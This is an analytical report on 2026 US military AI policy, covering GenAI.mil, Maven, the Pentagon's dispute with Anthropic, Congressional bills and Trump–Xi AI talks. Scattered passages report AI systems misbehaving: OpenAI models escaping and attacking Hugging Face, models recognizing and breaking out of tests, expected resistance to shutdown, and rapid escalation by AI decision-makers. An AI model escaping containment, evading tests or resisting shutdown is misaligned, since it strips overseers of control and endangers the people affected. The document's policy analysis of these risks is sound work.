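The department's plans to build computing centers are harder to reconcile with a treaty limiting AI training. In May, Stanley told Congress about an "AI Arsenal" of military computing centers. The biggest would draw at least 100 megawatts and let the government train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for the project in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. If the department starts training models of that size, it will be a developer as well as a customer, and the treaty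 would apply to it directly unless negotiators exempted it.

### Maven, GenAI.mil and the allies

When Project Maven began, intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of danger. Maven's engineers thought software could watch the video and alert an analyst when something interesting appeared. By May 2026, according to Stanley, the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users and served everyone from troops in the field to the president. He planned to make it a *program of record*, a permanent program with its own place in the defense budget. In the same testimony, he complained that such programs had too often delivered tools that were out of date on arrival, so the plan carries some risk for the department's best-known AI success.

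Accounts differ on AI's role in choosing targets. Michael said in June that people draw up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps them decide when to strike. But Singh cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Maven, proposed targets during the Iran campaign. Both accounts could be true if Michael meant the final list.

GenAI.mil is mostly for office work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a pop-up telling workers "I want YOU to use AI", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. At first it offered only a version of Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write, or five with AI.

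Officials have described the platform's growth with several numbers that don't count the same thing.

| When | Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Michael, in DefenseScoop | People using AI at the department when GenAI.mil opened |
| May 2026 | Over 1.2 million | Stanley | Apparently everyone who had used the platform so far |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Michael, in DefenseScoop | People using AI "every day", in his words |
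| 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | Pentagon, in Quiroz-Gutierrez | Total users |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Defense One's headline | Users in one week |

Michael's claim that 1.5 million people used the platform "every day" in June is hard to believe. That would be almost nine in ten of the 1.7 million total users at the end of August, and that total presumably includes people who tried it once and lost interest. He was probably giving the total number of users. The two September figures, 1.7 million in total and 2 million in one week, also conflict. Either the platform grew very fast once it had ChatGPT, or the figures came from different dates or methods.

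Growth from 80,000 to 2 million would be a 25-fold increase, but the first figure counts users of any AI tool and the second counts weekly users of one platform. Even so, well over a million people in a workforce of about three million had tried GenAI.mil within nine months, which is fast for a government department. Fewer people depend on it. DefenseScoop put the number of "power users" at about half a million in September.

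In the week of Coxon's posts, Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that partner countries lacked American resources and experience, and "they don't have the scale that we do". He meant NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) dates the remark to Wednesday 9 September and objects that Ukraine has done well with cheap autonomous weapons that it improves every few weeks, using far less computing power.

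If Stanley was right about the allies, a slowdown among democracies would be easier to arrange than it sounds, because nearly all the companies that would have to agree are American. But the allies would also be unable to make up for any ground the United States lost to China.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier before labelling it a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 Stanley's office, under an earlier chief, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous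 warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated those terms as a security problem.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

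Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The disagreement was over who should set the limits. The Pentagon has a good argument that commanders can't plan a war around a supplier's terms of service. But allowing any "lawful" use is a weak limit when the law is out of date and the government interprets it.

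Michael complained in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says this was apparently the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

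On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without Anthropic's limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

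Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and Altman later called it rushed, according to Singh.

The government put its reasons in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and he called the company increasingly "hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

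That email makes it harder to believe that Michael saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur. He could answer that he meant the danger of a supplier enforcing its limits during a war, which a contract without those limits would have removed.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The laws define the risk differently, and much of the result depends on that difference.

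| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage" or "subvert" a system | "Manipulate" a product to "deny" its function |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

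The early orders also conflicted. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the administration appealed on 2 April, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude, and so could defense contractors in work for other customers.

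In her August ruling, Lin found little support for the claims in Michael's memo. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticized them, which violated its right to free speech. She called the measures "illegal and baseless" but said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

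Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling in the Pentagon's favour. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but held that the company's motive didn't matter under the 2018 law. He answered the argument that Anthropic had no remote switch by replying that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". This part of the ruling depends on AI improving quickly. If models changed slowly, the military could keep using a version it had already tested, and a supplier would have fewer chances to alter the model in use.

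The two rulings conflict on free speech, but not on the definition of a supply-chain risk, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The refusal is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation fits that attempt better.

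Judge Karen Henderson dissented from Katsas's ruling. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception, not at a company openly enforcing its terms, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. This concern applies to safety as well as surveillance, because a supplier that believes its model isn't ready for some military task now has a strong commercial reason not to say so.

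On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

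### Removing Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. In a mid-July letter, the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could disregard the letter for the time being, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

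One reason for the confusion was Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was still using it to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems and test whether it could break into foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

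Stanley used the same phrase about a slowdown a month later. The phrase makes more sense for Mythos, because the agency would have lost a tool it already had.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. All of the Maven work had moved months earlier, according to Claims Journal. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they don't cover contractors' systems or unclassified work. With some work still to move, the department had overrun its 180-day deadline. Still, replacing a model that US forces had relied on in a war was a considerable achievement.

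The dispute is also awkward for the case against slowing down. The Pentagon chose to give up a leading AI supplier and accept months of disruption because it cared more about the terms of use. If it could do that safely, a short delay in getting better models seems unlikely to be disastrous. Michael could fairly reply that he had other American companies to turn to, and that a slowdown would delay all of their models at once.

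The administration has since prohibited the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of Americans in a national security memorandum of 6 June, as Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. The ban is weaker than Anthropic's because it does not cover lawful, authorized surveillance, the kind Anthropic thought existing law had failed to anticipate.

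### A grudge or a settled position

Michael had reasons to be irritated with Anthropic when he spoke about Coxon. He had negotiated with Amodei for three months, and two weeks earlier Lin had rejected his memo about the company. He had called Lin's first order a "disgrace" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic*, 2026). At the September conference he accused Anthropic of having "forum-shopped" for a friendly court, and he was waiting for the Washington judges to rule. Admitting that Anthropic's researchers understood the dangers of their own models would also have been inconvenient for him, because Anthropic had based its limit on autonomous weapons partly on that understanding.

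A grudge against Anthropic does not easily explain Michael's response to Coxon, a former employee who accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Michael could have cited the accusation as evidence that Anthropic was untrustworthy, but he dismissed it. Four days later he rejected a slowdown that the heads of OpenAI and xAI had also endorsed, although both companies supply the Pentagon.

His earlier remarks suggest a more ordinary explanation. He had long thought that the department used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In June he said he was worried about the "anti-data center movement", because China could build wherever it liked and local opposition might hold the United States back. He therefore already saw opposition to data centers as an obstacle to his plans when he blamed Coxon's popularity on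 "fear of data centers" in September.

The Pentagon's 2023 rejection of a six-month pause is even stronger evidence, because it came before the dispute and under a president of the other party. At an intelligence conference in St. Louis, John Sherman said that pausing risked losing the lead in AI to China or Russia. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community," he added, as Demarest reported. Michael and Stanley gave a similar reason three years later.

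Sherman also took pride in the United States developing and using AI responsibly, whereas the 2026 strategy titles its section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon's attitude to limits on AI had therefore hardened, although its position on slowing down had not changed. Sherman was responding to a call for AI laboratories to pause, not a proposal for governments to slow down together, so his refusal is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would have responded to a treaty.

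Michael would very probably have opposed a slowdown even if Anthropic had accepted his terms in February. The dispute may better explain why he talked about the researchers' fears rather than their evidence. The events of the summer changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. In their reported remarks, Michael and Stanley did not explain why those events should not change the Pentagon's position.

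## Criticism and proposals from Congress

No member of Congress appears to have answered Emil Michael or Cameron Stanley directly in September 2026. Legislators did criticize the Pentagon that month for putting AI to use too quickly and checking the results too little, but Michael and Stanley were defending the pace at which companies develop new models. A senator could want every targeting system audited and still agree with Stanley that the United States shouldn't slow down alone.

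James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, came closest to replying on 5 November, when he called for lasting talks with China about AI.

### Criticism in September

On 12 September, two days after Michael dismissed Coxon's warning, Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna of Florida told Fox News that the Pentagon must be able to immediately switch off any AI built into the country's defense systems, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *В США призвали Пентагон предусмотреть возможность немедленного отключения ИИ* (2026). An off switch wouldn't delay new models. It would help only if someone noticed the problem in time and the system didn't resist being shut down, and the worried researchers expect that a misaligned system would resist.

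In a letter, three Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures of military AI. The senators' committee posts gave the letter more weight. Mark Warner was the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons led the Democrats on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) quotes their "growing concern" that the agencies had put acceleration first.

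One failure was the false report about a Chinese ship, which the senators traced to Special Operations Command Pacific. The other was a strike on Minab, a town in southern Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. The senators relied on press reports, which are a good reason to investigate, but IANS points out that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

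Kalaycı (2026) reported in *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* that the call was public by 19 September, a day after CNN revealed the ship incident. Defense One didn't publish Stanley's remark until several days later, so the letter can't have been a reply to him.

The Pentagon's critics in the Senate were not generally hostile to military AI either. Senators who wanted answers from AI companies by 3 April had called themselves some of Congress's "most vocal proponents for the modernization of national security missions", according to Capitol Releases. Their complaint was about safeguards. In a March letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published, senators asked whether the companies had trained or tested their models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They also asked whether contracts required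 a human "on the loop", meaning a person who watches an autonomous system and can step in.

### The Minab school strike

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran. A March letter from Senator Warnock's office (2026) cited reports of at least 168 deaths, mostly of children. By July the reported toll was at least 175, including about 120 children, according to a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), which called the strike potentially the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

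The New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had reached a preliminary conclusion that US forces were responsible. The next day, House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs of California wrote to Hegseth. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether the military had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

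The Warnock letter of 27 March was a request to Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, for a bipartisan investigation ending in a public hearing. On 13 July senators were still asking Hegseth for the complete, unredacted results of the Pentagon's own investigation. In September, more than six months after the strike, Warner, Reed and Coons, some of the most senior Democrats on national security, were still asking for basic facts and citing news reports for what the software had done.

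If the reports about old data are right, the mistake at Minab could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and US officials blamed a targeting process that relied partly on outdated maps. A better model would not have prevented such an error unless someone had also given it newer data. Minab is therefore poor evidence for slowing AI development and much better evidence for checking a targeting system's data before using the system at high speed.

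### The hearing of 16 September

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The host was almost certainly the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. Its notice for a hearing on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, is undated, but the documents for the record include a newspaper article from 24 August 2026. The co-chairs were James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, who gave the opening remarks, and Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican. The commission can hold hearings and publish what it hears, but it cannot advance a bill.

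Its five witnesses were:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon. Three of the seven documents for the record were about other parties' use of AI: an AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians, the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of frontier models, and Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing targets in Gaza. The other four came from human rights groups, the Red Cross and the United Nations.

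Whether people can check AI-assisted targets in time depends on what the check involves. If American forces took six weeks to strike the 13,000 targets that Stanley reported in Iran, they struck about 310 a day. Spending half an hour checking each target would take about 155 hours of work a day, which the Pentagon can cover with about twenty analysts on eight-hour shifts. Urgent targets that someone has to approve within minutes are a bigger problem than the total workload.

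A check also does little good if it uses the same information as the software. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred proposed targets is wrong, or 130 of 13,000 targets. Analysts who look at fresh photographs and catch nine in ten of the mistakes would leave 13. Analysts who look at the old map the software used would approve nearly all 130.

The Pentagon generally responds to such concerns by saying that people remain in charge. In June, Michael said that people draw up target lists "independent of AI", which would mean they do much more than approve the final result. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials also argue AI must help American forces decide faster than their opponents. That is a reasonable military aim, but it leaves less time for human checks. Vincent also cites research suggesting that AI models acting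 as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly when time is short.

Human Rights Watch, one of the organizations that testified, had called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments agree on rules (Human Rights Watch, 2026). This went far beyond better checks and would have shut down a large part of what Maven does, but it wouldn't have slowed AI development.

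### Members closer to the Pentagon

Few members of Congress openly opposed Michael and Stanley, and just as few seem to have openly supported them. Members who agreed with them had little reason to say so, because the companies would keep developing AI at full speed unless Congress or the president acted.

In October, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told Vincent that adversaries were working "just as quickly to steal our most sensitive technology" as the Pentagon was working to buy it, and that he wanted to preserve America's "critical AI advantage". Banks took the race for granted, as Hegseth had in January, but he also wanted the Pentagon to know much more about its suppliers' security, a subject Hegseth's strategy hardly mentions. If Chinese spies copied the best American model, a six-month lead would disappear immediately, however fast the companies had built it. The Republican-led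 House report on Chinese models in November made a similar assumption about the race and also focused on stopping China from copying American work.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that oversees the Pentagon's work on technology. He opened a hearing on the subject by describing "an era of unprecedented innovation" and telling the department's witnesses that he looked forward to "getting smarter", according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. The welcome was friendly, but at a hearing in May 2025 he had raised a concern about accountability in the Pentagon's handling of AI, Oliverio recalls.

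There is also a good argument for leaving the pace of AI alone that doesn't depend on trusting the Pentagon. Congress changes laws slowly, so a limit that made sense when the United States had a six-month lead might still be in force two years later, after China had caught up. Members who wanted to lift it would need to pass another law. An agreement between companies or a presidential order would be much easier to undo.

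### What Congress can do

Unlike Michael and Stanley, Congress could make American companies slow down, for example by requiring a license to train a model above a certain size. It could also pass the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, which would let the companies agree on a common pace.

Congress can also affect AI development through its votes on spending and treaties. It decides whether the Pentagon gets the nearly $30 billion requested for its AI Arsenal. Refusing the money would keep the department from training very large models of its own but would not restrict AI companies. The Senate must approve any formal treaty by a two-thirds vote, so if all 100 senators voted, 34 could block a slowdown that a president had negotiated with China.

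By mid-September, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals relevant to the Pentagon's case differ considerably in what they would do.

| Measure | Who wanted it | Main effect | Would it slow American AI development? |
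|---|---|---|---|
| Containment language in the FRONTIER Act | Suhas Subramanyam (Democrat) | Responds to the escape of OpenAI's models | Possibly, depending on the wording |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Tom Barrett (Republican) | Limits military use | No |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Jim Banks (Republican), Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) | Adds oversight of suppliers | Very little |
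| Access for inspectors general | Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons (Democrats) | Adds oversight of past operations | No |
| Staff for the responsible-AI office | Government Accountability Office | Adds oversight inside the Pentagon | No |
| Stricter chip controls | Supporters in Congress | Restricts China's computing power | No, but it would slow Chinese development |

Of the members in this table, Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to the researchers' concern. In August he asked for new containment language in the FRONTIER Act because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill, which Kelley (2026) calls landmark legislation in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, in September. A containment rule would slow development, at least for companies with poor security, if it made companies stop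 testing their strongest models until they could hold them securely. The effect would be small if the rule only set a technical standard that companies could meet while they continued development.

### Who decides to kill

Congress had a particular reason to consider a law on autonomous weapons in 2026, as the main American rule on them was a Pentagon policy due for revision. The policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise it by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so. In June, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department was reducing the risk that such weapons would harm Americans and their allies, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

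A secretary of defense can rewrite a department directive, but a statute would bind every later secretary until Congress repealed it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the two armed services committees in June that federal law did not clearly prevent AI weapons from choosing and killing a person "without real human control" (ARI (2026)).

Members of Congress proposed two bills to fill the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) appeared on 8 June. On 17 July, Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs introduced a House bill to ensure that humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Trump and Xi would endorse human involvement in military AI decisions that November, but their endorsement would not bind commanders as a statute does.

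Bills like these would ban fully autonomous weapons that kill without human approval. They would do less to stop a person from approving a bad target, which is what the witnesses on 16 September were worried about. If someone approved the Minab strike based on old data, the strike would have met a legal requirement for a human decision. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to set standards for the quality of the decision, such as how recent the information must be.

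### The October bill on frontier models

Banks and Gillibrand proposed a bill in October that would use the Pentagon's buying power to learn more about the companies that make frontier models. It would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Defense Department and meet some other conditions. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

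According to Vincent, the information companies would have to disclose includes their security practices, who has access to their model *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody asked for. Every 90 days, a company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model.

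The two sponsors gave different reasons. Banks wanted to stop insider threats and protect the American lead. Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, said the Pentagon was moving towards using extremely powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", which could be catastrophic for national security. Their agreement suggests that oversight can attract people who would not support a slowdown.

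The bill would also give the Pentagon regular evidence on the questions that Michael did not address in September. Coxon and his former colleagues had described models that recognize tests and break out of them. Officials would find it harder to attribute this concern to a well-written tweet, because the department would receive reports of such behavior within days.

The bill has two weak points. The seven-day deadline starts when a company discovers that a problem is "material", which leaves the company some room to decide that it isn't. The bill also covers companies only through their contracts, so it probably wouldn't cover a leading developer without a large Pentagon deal. That developer could be Anthropic, which was not among the eight technology companies that signed agreements with the department in May for the use of their AI on classified networks.

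In July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked for the companies to publish the full text of their military AI contracts, citing fears about autonomous weapons, surveillance and civilian harm, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). Publication would have shown the public what the contracts meant in practice by "lawful operational use", but it would not have changed the pace of AI development.

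### The annual defense bill

Most AI bills never become law on their own, so members of Congress try to attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. The act sets military policy and approves defense programs. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to include safety, ethical and legal safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act.

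Congress was still arguing over the bill's AI provisions in December. As of 3 December, members were considering stricter chip export controls and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

Supporters of either racing or a slowdown can want those controls, because Amodei's plan ties the length of a slowdown to the American lead. But Beijing had already objected to the controls, so putting them into law could make a mutual agreement harder to reach.

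### Three people in ten posts

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October about the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The Responsible AI Division, part of Stanley's office, had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. According to Oliverio, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April.

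A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended that the department address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

Stanley had been in his job only a few weeks when the auditors counted three people, so he inherited most of the problem. But the January strategy's 30-day deadline for new models left his office little time for checks. In August, War on the Rocks argued that the Pentagon was pushing deployment far ahead of independent testing, and that the responsible-AI office had taken on checking new systems without the capacity to do it.

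This is the easiest criticism for the Pentagon to act on. Hiring seven people would cost almost nothing next to a $30 billion computing program, and it wouldn't shorten the American lead. It might speed adoption, since commanders are more likely to use tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

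### Walkinshaw and talks with China

Walkinshaw's proposal was the most relevant to Michael's case against a treaty. Two days after the midterm elections, he called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents attacking its computer systems "and their water authorities" any more than Americans do, according to DiMolfetta and Robles.

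An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack a Chinese water company as easily as an American one, and neither government gains if it does. This shared interest does not show that China would accept slower development, because Beijing could want help against escaped agents and still want its companies to catch up as quickly as possible.

A permanent dialogue is a sensible response to Michael's "fantasyland" objection, because it would give negotiators years to work out what each side could accept and how to verify compliance, as they had before the 1963 test ban. It also wouldn't reduce the United States' lead, since American companies could keep working at full speed during the talks.

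## What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump and Xi had already agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Walkinshaw called for lasting talks with China in November. They made that decision at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Michael had dismissed the hope of a grand deal at a presidential visit as "fantasyland", and neither meeting produced one. The two meetings produced a few smaller results, including a reported understanding about how Michael's department may use AI.

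### What each side wanted in September

AI was on the agenda well before Coxon's posts. In July Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda at the Washington meeting. Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

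The Americans had the modest practical aim of creating a channel for AI incidents. Bessent focused on this when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China sent its senior trade negotiators, who had never before held talks devoted to AI with the Americans, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

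At the White House on the morning of 24 September, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and for working together to prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. The ministry's account of his remarks on AI contains no request for slower development.

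Trump, who wanted even less, wrote before the summit that he and Xi would discuss super intelligence but that he would like to "leave it exactly where it is". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a person who commits a crime with AI, but usually only after the damage is done, and they can't charge a model that escapes by itself. Both presidents had rebuffed the American technology industry's calls to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

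Michael was therefore right that there would be no grand deal, but this was easy to predict. Neither government had proposed a slowdown, Campbell had also judged a sweeping agreement unlikely, and Michael worked for Trump, one of the two presidents who would have had to agree. The summit didn't test whether China would accept an American request for a slowdown, because Trump didn't make one.

### A dialogue and a hotline

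Late on Friday 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills. His remark slightly understates the channel but is fair about limits on AI, since the governments agreed to none.

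Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages between the leaders travelled. The hotline agreement limited no weapons, but the two governments signed a nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later. Similarly, if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese water company, a quick message over an AI hotline saying that nobody had ordered the attack might stop Beijing from retaliating, provided officials there believed it.

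After the spring's false report about a Chinese ship, American officials could have used a channel like this to ask about the cargo, but a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report may not count as an AI incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Either side could also refuse to answer a call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Beijing declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

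The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. But the Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used the term "AI", announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The choice of word matters little in itself, but the difference seems a reason to wait for a Chinese text before accepting an American description of what China has agreed to. In November, no such text appeared for the most interesting claim.

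### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

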